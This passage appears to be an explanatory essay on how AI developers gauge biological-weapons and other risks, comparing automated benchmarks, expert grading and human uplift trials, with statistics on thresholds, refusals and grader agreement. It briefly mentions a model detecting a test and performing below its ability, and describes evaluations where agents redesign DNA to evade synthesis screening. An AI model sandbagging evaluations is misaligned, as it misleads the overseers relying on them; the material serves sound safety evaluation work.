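# Cheap automated tests and costly human studies as indicators of AI risk

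## The two kinds of measurement

AI developers and governments use two kinds of measurement to estimate how dangerous a new AI model is before many people can use it. An automated test gives the model a fixed set of tasks and a computer scores the results, so a developer can rerun it on every new version. In a human study, either specialists grade the model's work, or volunteers attempt a task with the model's help while similar volunteers attempt it without. Human studies cost far more and take far longer, so nobody repeats all of them for every model. But they come closer to measuring what matters, which is what people can do with the AI. Many of the examples come from biology because people fear that a large language model (the sort of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) could help someone make a biological weapon.

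### One question, three ways to answer it

Developers have to answer questions like whether a new model helps an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a safety document with each release. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, sets a threshold at significantly helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

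An exam is the cheapest kind of measurement. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Software marks the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and human experts averaged 0.221.

Specialists can also judge a model's work directly. In an expert-graded task, they grade something the model produced alone, such as a plan. Anthropic used a looser version in which specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence steered the model through a catastrophic scenario and then rated the result. They used one scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights a world-leading expert might offer), and another from 0 to 3 for whether the plan could work. The biologists' median score on the first scale was 2, which in the rubric means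 specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time.

The most direct measurement is a human uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and found no significant difference in how many completed a laboratory workflow. Anthropic has run cheaper controlled trials in which people spent up to two days writing a weapons-acquisition plan, with or without the model, and biodefence experts graded the plans. These trials also randomise people, but they assess written plans rather than laboratory work.

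The model scored more than twice as high as the experts on the exam, and the specialists found it useful, but the laboratory trial detected no effect. Part of this mismatch comes from the age of the models, since the trial used models from mid-2025 and the other results come from a much later one. Age cannot explain all of it, because the 2025 models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models), and Hong and colleagues concluded that there was a gap between such scores and usefulness in a real laboratory.

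### Proxy, target and uplift

The target is what we want to know, in this case how much the model helps a novice complete the dangerous task. Nobody can measure that directly, because it would mean asking people to make a weapon. Even the laboratory trial used tasks that only approximate the dangerous work. An automated proxy is a test that a machine runs and scores, and its result is used in place of the target.

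Uplift is the change in what people achieve with access to an AI system, compared with similar people who lack it. A model with extensive knowledge of virology may still give no uplift if the user does not know what to ask or could have found the same information on the web. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied the term to misuse by bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. The paper prefers the neutral "treatment effect", since "uplift" suggests that people always do better with AI, when they may do the same or worse.

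A gold standard is the measurement against which researchers check the others. For biological risk that is usually the human uplift trial, though it is somewhat less reliable than the term suggests. The original analysis of the 2025 trial counted four people in the AI group as having requested the wrong materials for one task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND went through the participants' notebooks, they counted 27 who had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. This didn't change the count of who completed the task, but it changed the explanation for the failures a good deal, since many people whom the first analysis had placed at the hands-on stage had gone wrong before it.

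### Reliability and validity

Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute that they cannot observe directly and instead measure through a score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and a score loses it when it no longer tracks its construct. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) reduces the issue to two questions from graduate school journal clubs: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? The virology exam measures the ability to pick correct answers about virology. It is much less obvious whether that supports a claim about novices in laboratories.

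A test can fail to measure its construct properly in two ways. It may cover only part of the construct, as when a written exam doesn't test how well a novice handles equipment or frames a question. Or something unrelated may raise the score, such as a model's ability to spot patterns in multiple-choice tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both as threats. Trials can go wrong too, because randomisation gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", in that paper's phrase, if the researchers choose a poor outcome to measure.

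Reliability, a separate property, means that a test gives the same result when repeated. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology exam, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful differences in ability, which seems right, because changes of three or four hundredths are small beside the gap between these scores and the experts' 0.221. The exam is reliable enough to show that these models beat experts on its questions, but too coarse to rank models with similar scores. Rerunning it would not show whether the score is related to what novices can do.

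The difference is clearer in another of Anthropic's automated tests, which measures whether a model can design genetic material that would get past the safety screening of companies that sell synthetic DNA. According to Anthropic, the automatic scoring may reject some workable designs and pass others that would have no biological function. Such a scorer could give the same wrong verdicts every time. Anthropic doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work, and plans to drop the test.

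Expert grades tend to have the opposite problem. They measure something closer to the risk itself, but the graders disagree. Two of Anthropic's chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment ("CB" stands for chemical and biological), notes that only these three people rated the model on chemical weapons. With so few graders, the result could change if one of them revised their rating.

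Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which sorts the evidence for validity into several types. Evidence can show whether the tasks cover the relevant ground, whether scores agree with other tests of the same skill and diverge from tests of different ones, and whether scores predict what happens later or in real use. Prediction matters most for a test meant to stand in for a trial, but it is also the hardest to check because checking it requires running the trial. Benchmark builders often skip much easier steps. The survey cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

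The difficulty grows with the distance between what a test measures and the risk it is meant to indicate. A correct exam answer is taken as evidence of knowledge, knowledge as evidence of good advice, and good advice as evidence that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. Any of these inferences could fail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes validity as eroding along such chains of proxies, and found that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed (143 of them) rely on a single question and reply. A novice in a laboratory, by contrast, would consult the model for weeks.

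### SecureBio's ranking of the evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a four-tier ranking to explain why people use automated tests despite these weaknesses. "Evals" is the field's shorthand for evaluations, mostly automated ones.

Theoretical arguments form the lowest tier. People reasoned from the failures of past weapons programmes, interviewed experts and ran forecasting exercises. This work was cheap and persuaded enough people to pay for better evidence, but it does little to convince anyone who doubts that skill in one domain carries over to another. The next tier is evals, which for SecureBio range from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment, and include experts questioning a model by hand. SecureBio compares evals to the test-tube studies of drug development, which come between reasoning about a mechanism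 and trying the drug on patients. The third tier is real-world uplift studies, in which people attempt real laboratory work. The top tier is an AI-enabled incident or a near-miss.

Even an incident might not be conclusive. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will most likely be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that the model made the difference. Evidence from the top tier also comes too late to prevent the harm. In practice, decisions therefore have to rest on the middle two tiers.

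The tiers rank kinds of evidence, but a good study in a lower tier can be better evidence than a poor one in a higher tier. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends and a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote, and it counts only the 2025 trial as large enough among the uplift studies so far. An eval in which a model must redesign a pathogen's genome is better evidence than a quiz on college virology, though both belong to the same tier.

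SecureBio considered placing demonstrations, such as transcripts in which a model gives an alarming answer, between theory and evals, but decided not to give them a tier. A transcript can prove that a capability exists, but it doesn't show how often the model would answer that way, whether the answer would work, or whether a web search would have done as well. SecureBio treats demonstrations as a way to present evidence from evals and trials to people who will not read the studies, not as a substitute for that evidence.

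SecureBio builds evals, including some that Anthropic uses, so it has a stake in their reputation, but the post lists their failings at length and places trials above them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, is less favourable to evals. It finds that existing ones give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, and that answering the sceptics will probably take physical uplift studies. The two positions are fairly close. SecureBio values evals chiefly as the best cheap, comparable and repeatable evidence available, and concedes that the link between their scores and real harm is poorly understood. It adds that a low score gives more confidence that a danger is absent, if the testers drew out the model's full ability. This is compatible with Epoch AI's complaint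 that a high score does not establish that a danger is present.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An indicator of risk can lead a developer into two errors. A missed danger (false negative) is concluding that a model gives novices no real help when it does, and a false alarm (false positive) is concluding that it helps when it does not.

Tests often miss dangers because of poor elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's full ability, and a determined user may get more out of a model than a standard test run does. Refusals also hide ability, so Anthropic took several of its scores from a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Tests can raise a false alarm when their answers have leaked into the model's training data, or when the model has real knowledge that a novice cannot use.

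SecureBio holds that a missed danger costs "much, much" more than a false alarm in this field, because the harm could be a catastrophe. It draws the contrast with drug approval, where the cost of a false negative has a limit. The consequence is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing the danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as safe has an expected cost of *pM*, and treating it as dangerous costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Caution is the cheaper course whenever

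*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should treat the model as dangerous at any probability above 1 percent. The figure of 99 is only an illustration, and SecureBio gives no ratio. If the ratio is large enough, no test result could bring the probability below the cutoff, and testing would be pointless. False alarms also do harm. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a second, higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities. Such restrictions can also block legitimate researchers. For the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, the company says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability without being sure that they do. Both choices risk a false alarm to avoid missing a danger.

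Cheap tests are most useful for ruling out risks, since a model that plainly lacks some piece of knowledge cannot teach it to anyone. But wrongly ruling out a risk is also the most harmful mistake. Recent models score too high on several tests for those tests to rule out risk. Anthropic sets in advance the score it considers notable on each test, and Mythos 5.1 passed that score on the virology exam and on two longer virology tasks. The company concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the lower threshold. When a high score leaves the risk uncertain like this, a trial would be worth running.

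Trials, however, go out of date. SecureBio imagines a large trial that ends with a clear result two months before the next generation of models appears, and asks whether anyone could say anything sensible about the new models without repeating the trial. A reader of the post noted that a positive result should carry over, so long as models only become more capable. A null result may not carry over, even under that condition. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the 2025 trial made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

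Developers already rely on cheaper evidence between human studies. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by Anthropic's outside reviewers, warns that slow expert grading may become impractical as models advance faster, and calls for new automated tests. SecureBio hopes that a few good trials could "anchor" a much larger and cheaper programme of automated monitoring. All three positions depend on how far cheap tests can guide decisions between costly studies.

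## How an automated risk test is built and scored

### From a threat to a set of questions

A risk test starts with an account of how someone could cause the harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a biological weapon into stages: choosing an agent, designing it, building it, testing it, improving it and releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts from the stage where the company expects novices to get stuck, which is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people seldom write down).

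Test designers then pick the stages they can examine on a computer and work with specialists to write tasks for them. SecureBio tries to make each test measure one specific capability, according to one of its speakers in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A public list of questions about making weapons would help an attacker, so Li and colleagues asked instead about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, resembles it or forms part of it. They covered the release stage only through historical cases.

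The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with four options each. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000, or about $50 a question. Researchers also use it to check whether they have made a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI suspects that this second purpose explains why many of the questions read like a science quiz.

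The Virology Capabilities Test is smaller and harder than WMDP. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would get about 25 percent of WMDP questions right, but only about one in 64 virology questions with six statements. According to SecureBio, the questions cover practical methods that could be used for good or harm, and leave out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous.

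In other SecureBio tests, the model does the work instead of answering questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (models that can run software and act on the results) three DNA assembly tasks. The agents had to design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, redesign such pieces to escape suppliers' safety screening, and write code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. A program checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave partial credit.

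### What experts score

A model's score means little without human scores on the same test. The 36 experts who took the virology test averaged only 22.1 percent, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Much of the reason is that an answer counts as correct only if all six statements are judged correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time would get all six right only 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), if the errors were independent. On the same assumption, the experts' average corresponds to judging about 78 percent of statements correctly, and Claude Mythos 5.1's score of 58 percent corresponds to about 91 percent. The model is clearly ahead, but the raw scores exaggerate its lead in knowledge.

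For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming. They paid $200 for each finished task, allowed up to five hours and used screenshots to check that nobody consulted an AI. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task, and the work took 175 hours in all. The experts averaged 0.33 for designing fragments, 0.22 for evading screening and 0.20 for programming the robot. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00.

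These experts could probably have done better. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, but the test required a script, and several people made coding errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that experts fell behind most consistently on coding, and suggests that the screening task may be the more relevant measure because it depends more on biological creativity. Part of the gap between models and experts is therefore due to programming skill, and a weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

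### Drawing out the model's full ability

Poor elicitation lowers a model's score, as Liu and colleagues saw when they tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, wrote the robot's instructions, and a human assistant passed back any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect the model had not always checked its work in the simulator, although it could have. Any real user would pass on error messages, so the simulated test understated what a person could get from the model.

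A model's score can also depend on its budget. In an Anthropic test on designing RNA sequences, human participants could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* prices a million tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The model's scores on this test still had room to rise, so a larger budget might have raised them.

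A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. Testers can count a refusal as wrong, leave it out or count it as correct, and this choice can change the conclusion. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. It scores 63.3 percent if those 16 count as wrong, 86 percent if they are left out and 90 percent if they count as correct, so only the first rule puts it below the threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model.

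Leaving out refusals can also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score for designing fragments in ABC-Bench, but it refused more than half of the attempts. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer.

Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the trained tendency to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the normal version of that model refused a screening-evasion task, while the helpful-only version set a new record on it. Testing only the normal version would have revealed nothing about the model's ability to do the task. However, Anthropic found that its own helpful-only versions still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

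### Comparing the score with a threshold

To interpret a score, developers compare it with a threshold that they set beforehand, often from expert results. On the virology test, the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounds this to 31 percent and uses it as an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. The company runs four tests of whether a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and these were Astra's results in September 2026:

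| Test | Format | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers on published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

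Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. As a precaution, the company decided to treat the model as capable of such help, but it added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion.

The virology result depends little on who runs the test. In its own run, SecureBio measured 57.8 percent for Astra, almost the same as Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1. Earlier in 2026, SecureBio had measured 52.0 percent for GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test, and about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. High scores also extend beyond the largest companies' newest models. November's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52 percent for Beam on the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1 percent.

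Nobody has shown that novices start to succeed in the laboratory once a model reaches experts' test scores, though those scores are a convenient cutoff. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the cutoffs on its newest tests for its higher risk threshold, which includes helping experts develop dangerous new threats. It calls these cutoffs preliminary.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers state what results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A company that had not set the conditions in advance could decide after seeing a score that it was not worrying. Company reports from early 2025 fell well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of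 19 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

### What a high score leaves out

In June 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the remaining tests came with so little detail that outsiders could not tell what they measured. Ho and Berg found no published biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

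Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative than WMDP because its questions target practical know-how that people cannot look up. They were less impressed by the original ProtocolQA, in which a model looks for errors planted in published protocols. A real attacker could simply read the correct protocol. OpenAI's version requires written answers but keeps the planted errors, so it is weak reassurance that Astra stayed below the threshold on this test, the only one of the four in the table where it did.

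Ho and Berg also examine two objections from people who doubt that language models make biological weapons much more likely. The first is that laboratory work requires physical skill, which people learn by practice and written tests can't measure. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that the tests mostly miss both physical skill and access to a laboratory, but they don't find either objection decisive. Virologists do not seem to rate physical skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

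The agentic tasks come closer to real work, but an agent can complete them largely by writing code, which Liu and colleagues name as their most important limitation. A plan that earns a full score may also be one that few people could use. On a harder version of the screening task, a helpful-only version of Astra produced the first answer that SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts raised concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

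### What a low score can rule out

A low score is often easier to interpret than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that the model can combine its knowledge into the steps of making a weapon.

The asymmetry comes from the way the steps combine. Suppose a project needs *n* steps, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of getting through step *i* after completing the earlier ones. The chance of finishing is

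*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

which can never be larger than the smallest of these numbers. One hopeless step is enough to make the project fail, but success at a few steps settles very little. Imagine that a novice with AI help has a 95 percent chance at each of three tested steps, and so an 86 percent chance of passing all three. If there are seven untested steps and each is a coin toss, the chance of finishing is below 1 percent. If the untested steps are all easy, it stays close to 86 percent. A test that covers only the steps that are easy to write questions about cannot distinguish these cases, and anyone who takes its score as the chance of success may greatly overstate the danger.

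A low score can rule out a danger only if the attacker needs the model's help with the step being tested. The model's failure does not hinder someone who already has the skill or can find the answer online. The test must also cover the route that the attacker would take. Li and colleagues warn that poor performance on a few specific routes does not show that a model is safe across all of them.

The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which is the hardest condition to confirm. A low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability, the testers gave it too little time, or it detected the test and performed below its ability. Epoch AI points out that companies have an incentive to test too lightly, because evidence of danger creates more safety work for them, and suggests trusting outside testers more.

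OpenAI still relies on low scores for its higher risk threshold. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four current tests for it. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein, and Astra's best result was 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60. OpenAI reasons that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a poor result may indicate limited ability at the harder task. OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores. But it describes all its results as a lower bound, since further training, better prompts or longer runs could raise them. On another of the four tests, about a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600, so modestly better elicitation could raise the score above the cutoff.

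A low score can mean little by itself. Astra scored zero on a test that OpenAI is retiring, in which the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Picking one at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task more than what it knew about proteins.

For the RNA test, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic raise the model's budget, show how the score changes as the budget grows, or justify the current limit. A score that levels off well below the threshold even with a much larger budget would be a far better reason to rule out a danger than a low score at one fixed budget.

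## Expert-graded tasks and the automated graders that imitate them

Experts have to grade tasks such as writing a research plan or making a large change to a computer program, because these have no answer key. Such tasks can cover more of the ability being measured than a multiple-choice exam marked by computer. But unlike a trial in which people use the AI, they don't show whether a novice could get the same work out of the model. The best-documented examples come from office work and programming, where publishing the details does not help an attacker.

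### Comparing the model's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, each with a request and a finished product. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other people in the same occupation judged whether the model's version or the human's was better, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time.

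Removing the labels did not make the comparison completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised these habits could favour or mark down a model's work because of them.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields including architecture, video games and data analysis. The projects took a human 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators compared the AI's result with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent,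 according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Both studies came out in October 2025 and measured how often AI work was at least as good as a professional's, but the best results were 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the freelance projects. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were tested in both, so the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. GDPval's tasks were fairly contained and came with all the information the model needed. The freelance projects were longer and often involved video, audio or 3D design, and many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupted files or videos that stopped after a few seconds. Even when experts grade accurately, we can learn little about the risk if the task is much easier or harder than what an attacker would have to do.

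### Grading against a rubric

A comparison shows which of two pieces of work is better, but both could be bad. A rubric lists what good work must contain, so each piece can be judged on its own. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to write 413 questions based on cases from their careers, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two experts then marked each answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and ranked it against the other answers.

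An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60 percent of the checklist. Claude Fable 5, the best of six models, solved 56.9 percent of the questions. Human experts' answers to 33 of the questions scored 92.4 percent under the same blind marking.

The checklist made the experts somewhat more consistent. Arnal and colleagues measured how similarly two experts ordered the models' answers with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.43 for orders based on the checklist and 0.34 for the experts' own rankings. But a checklist can miss what matters. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the freelance projects and found that work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they chose overall judgements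 instead.

### Would a maintainer merge this?

Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to an open-source program, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official version. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real problems from such projects but replaces the maintainer with automated tests. Epoch AI explains that the model gets the code and a description of the problem and writes a patch. One set of tests then checks that the patch fixes the problem, and another checks that everything else still works.

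METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automated tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 tasks. METR's researchers reviewed some of the model's patches by hand and found none that a project could merge without changes.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and nobody told them which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR expressed each model's result as a share of that figure. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

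After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the problem. The tests missed these failures because they check only the behaviour that the test writers thought to check.

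OpenAI points out that tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the problems.

METR found that a pass rate on automated tests, read literally, greatly overstated how much of the models' code was ready to use. It does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise, and better prompting might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025.

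### Writing the maintainers' standards into a test

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to close this gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into criteria that a machine can apply. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero because a maintainer would refuse the change. The rest, such as readability, only raise or lower the score.

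One task is to write a single new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was the same either way, so a test of behaviour would not detect the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a blocker.

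FrontierCode also checks whether a patch changes more files than it should, and runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. The people who write each task test their own criteria by trying to cheat them with deliberately bad solutions, and by checking whether they wrongly reject unusual but valid ones.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers than version 1.1, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent on version 1.1 and 45.5 percent on 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. The models looked much closer in ability on the older version, but stricter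 grading may not explain all of the difference, because the tasks changed too.

The maintainers set their grading criteria in advance, so Cognition can grade a new model without consulting them again. But the criteria cover only the faults the maintainers foresaw, and newer models may make different ones. Asking maintainers to review a sample of passing solutions, as METR did, would show how many faults the criteria miss.

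### How an automated grader works, and where it errs

A fixed test can't easily measure whether code is readable, so FrontierCode has a language model judge it. Most automated graders also rely on a language model. Developers give it the task, the response and some instructions, often with a rubric or a sample answer, and it returns a score or picks the better of two responses. Developers can also train a model specifically to grade, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Each GDPval comparison took an expert over an hour, and the main results required nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model tested, so OpenAI had good reason to want a cheaper method. It still recommends using human experts and does not consider its automated grader a full substitute for them.

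Automated graders make systematic errors as well as random ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) list several known biases in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. A verdict may depend on which response comes first, on the wording of the instructions, or on gaps in the grader's knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that graders also tend to favour their own writing, so Arnal and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as the grader, which had not written any of the answers in their study.

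Small error rates matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's replies are dangerous, and that an automated grader catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.116,

or 11.6 percent of all replies, nearly six times the true rate. Grading more replies would not help, because the same error would recur, though statisticians can correct for it if experts grade a small sample too.

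In EuroExec the automated grader put the six models in the same order as the experts did, but it exaggerated the distances between them. These are the average scores on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Experts | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

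This would matter little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best, but it would matter to a developer with a fixed threshold. With a cutoff of 3.5, the experts would place Gemini 3.1 Pro above the line and the automated grader would place it below. If the scale measured danger, a developer relying on the automated grader would miss it.

### What agreement means when experts disagree

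Developers usually justify an automated grader by how often it agrees with experts. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with a human expert 66 percent of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so the similar percentages don't show that the grader is almost as good as an expert.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, removes the part due to chance:

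κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction makes a large difference for the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time about whether to accept a piece of work. In 2025 they were rejecting nearly everything. Suppose two evaluators each accepted 4 percent of the work at random, without looking at it. Both would accept 0.04² = 0.2 percent of it and both would reject 0.96² = 92.2 percent, so they would agree about 92.3 percent of the time. Kappa would then be

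(0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.27,

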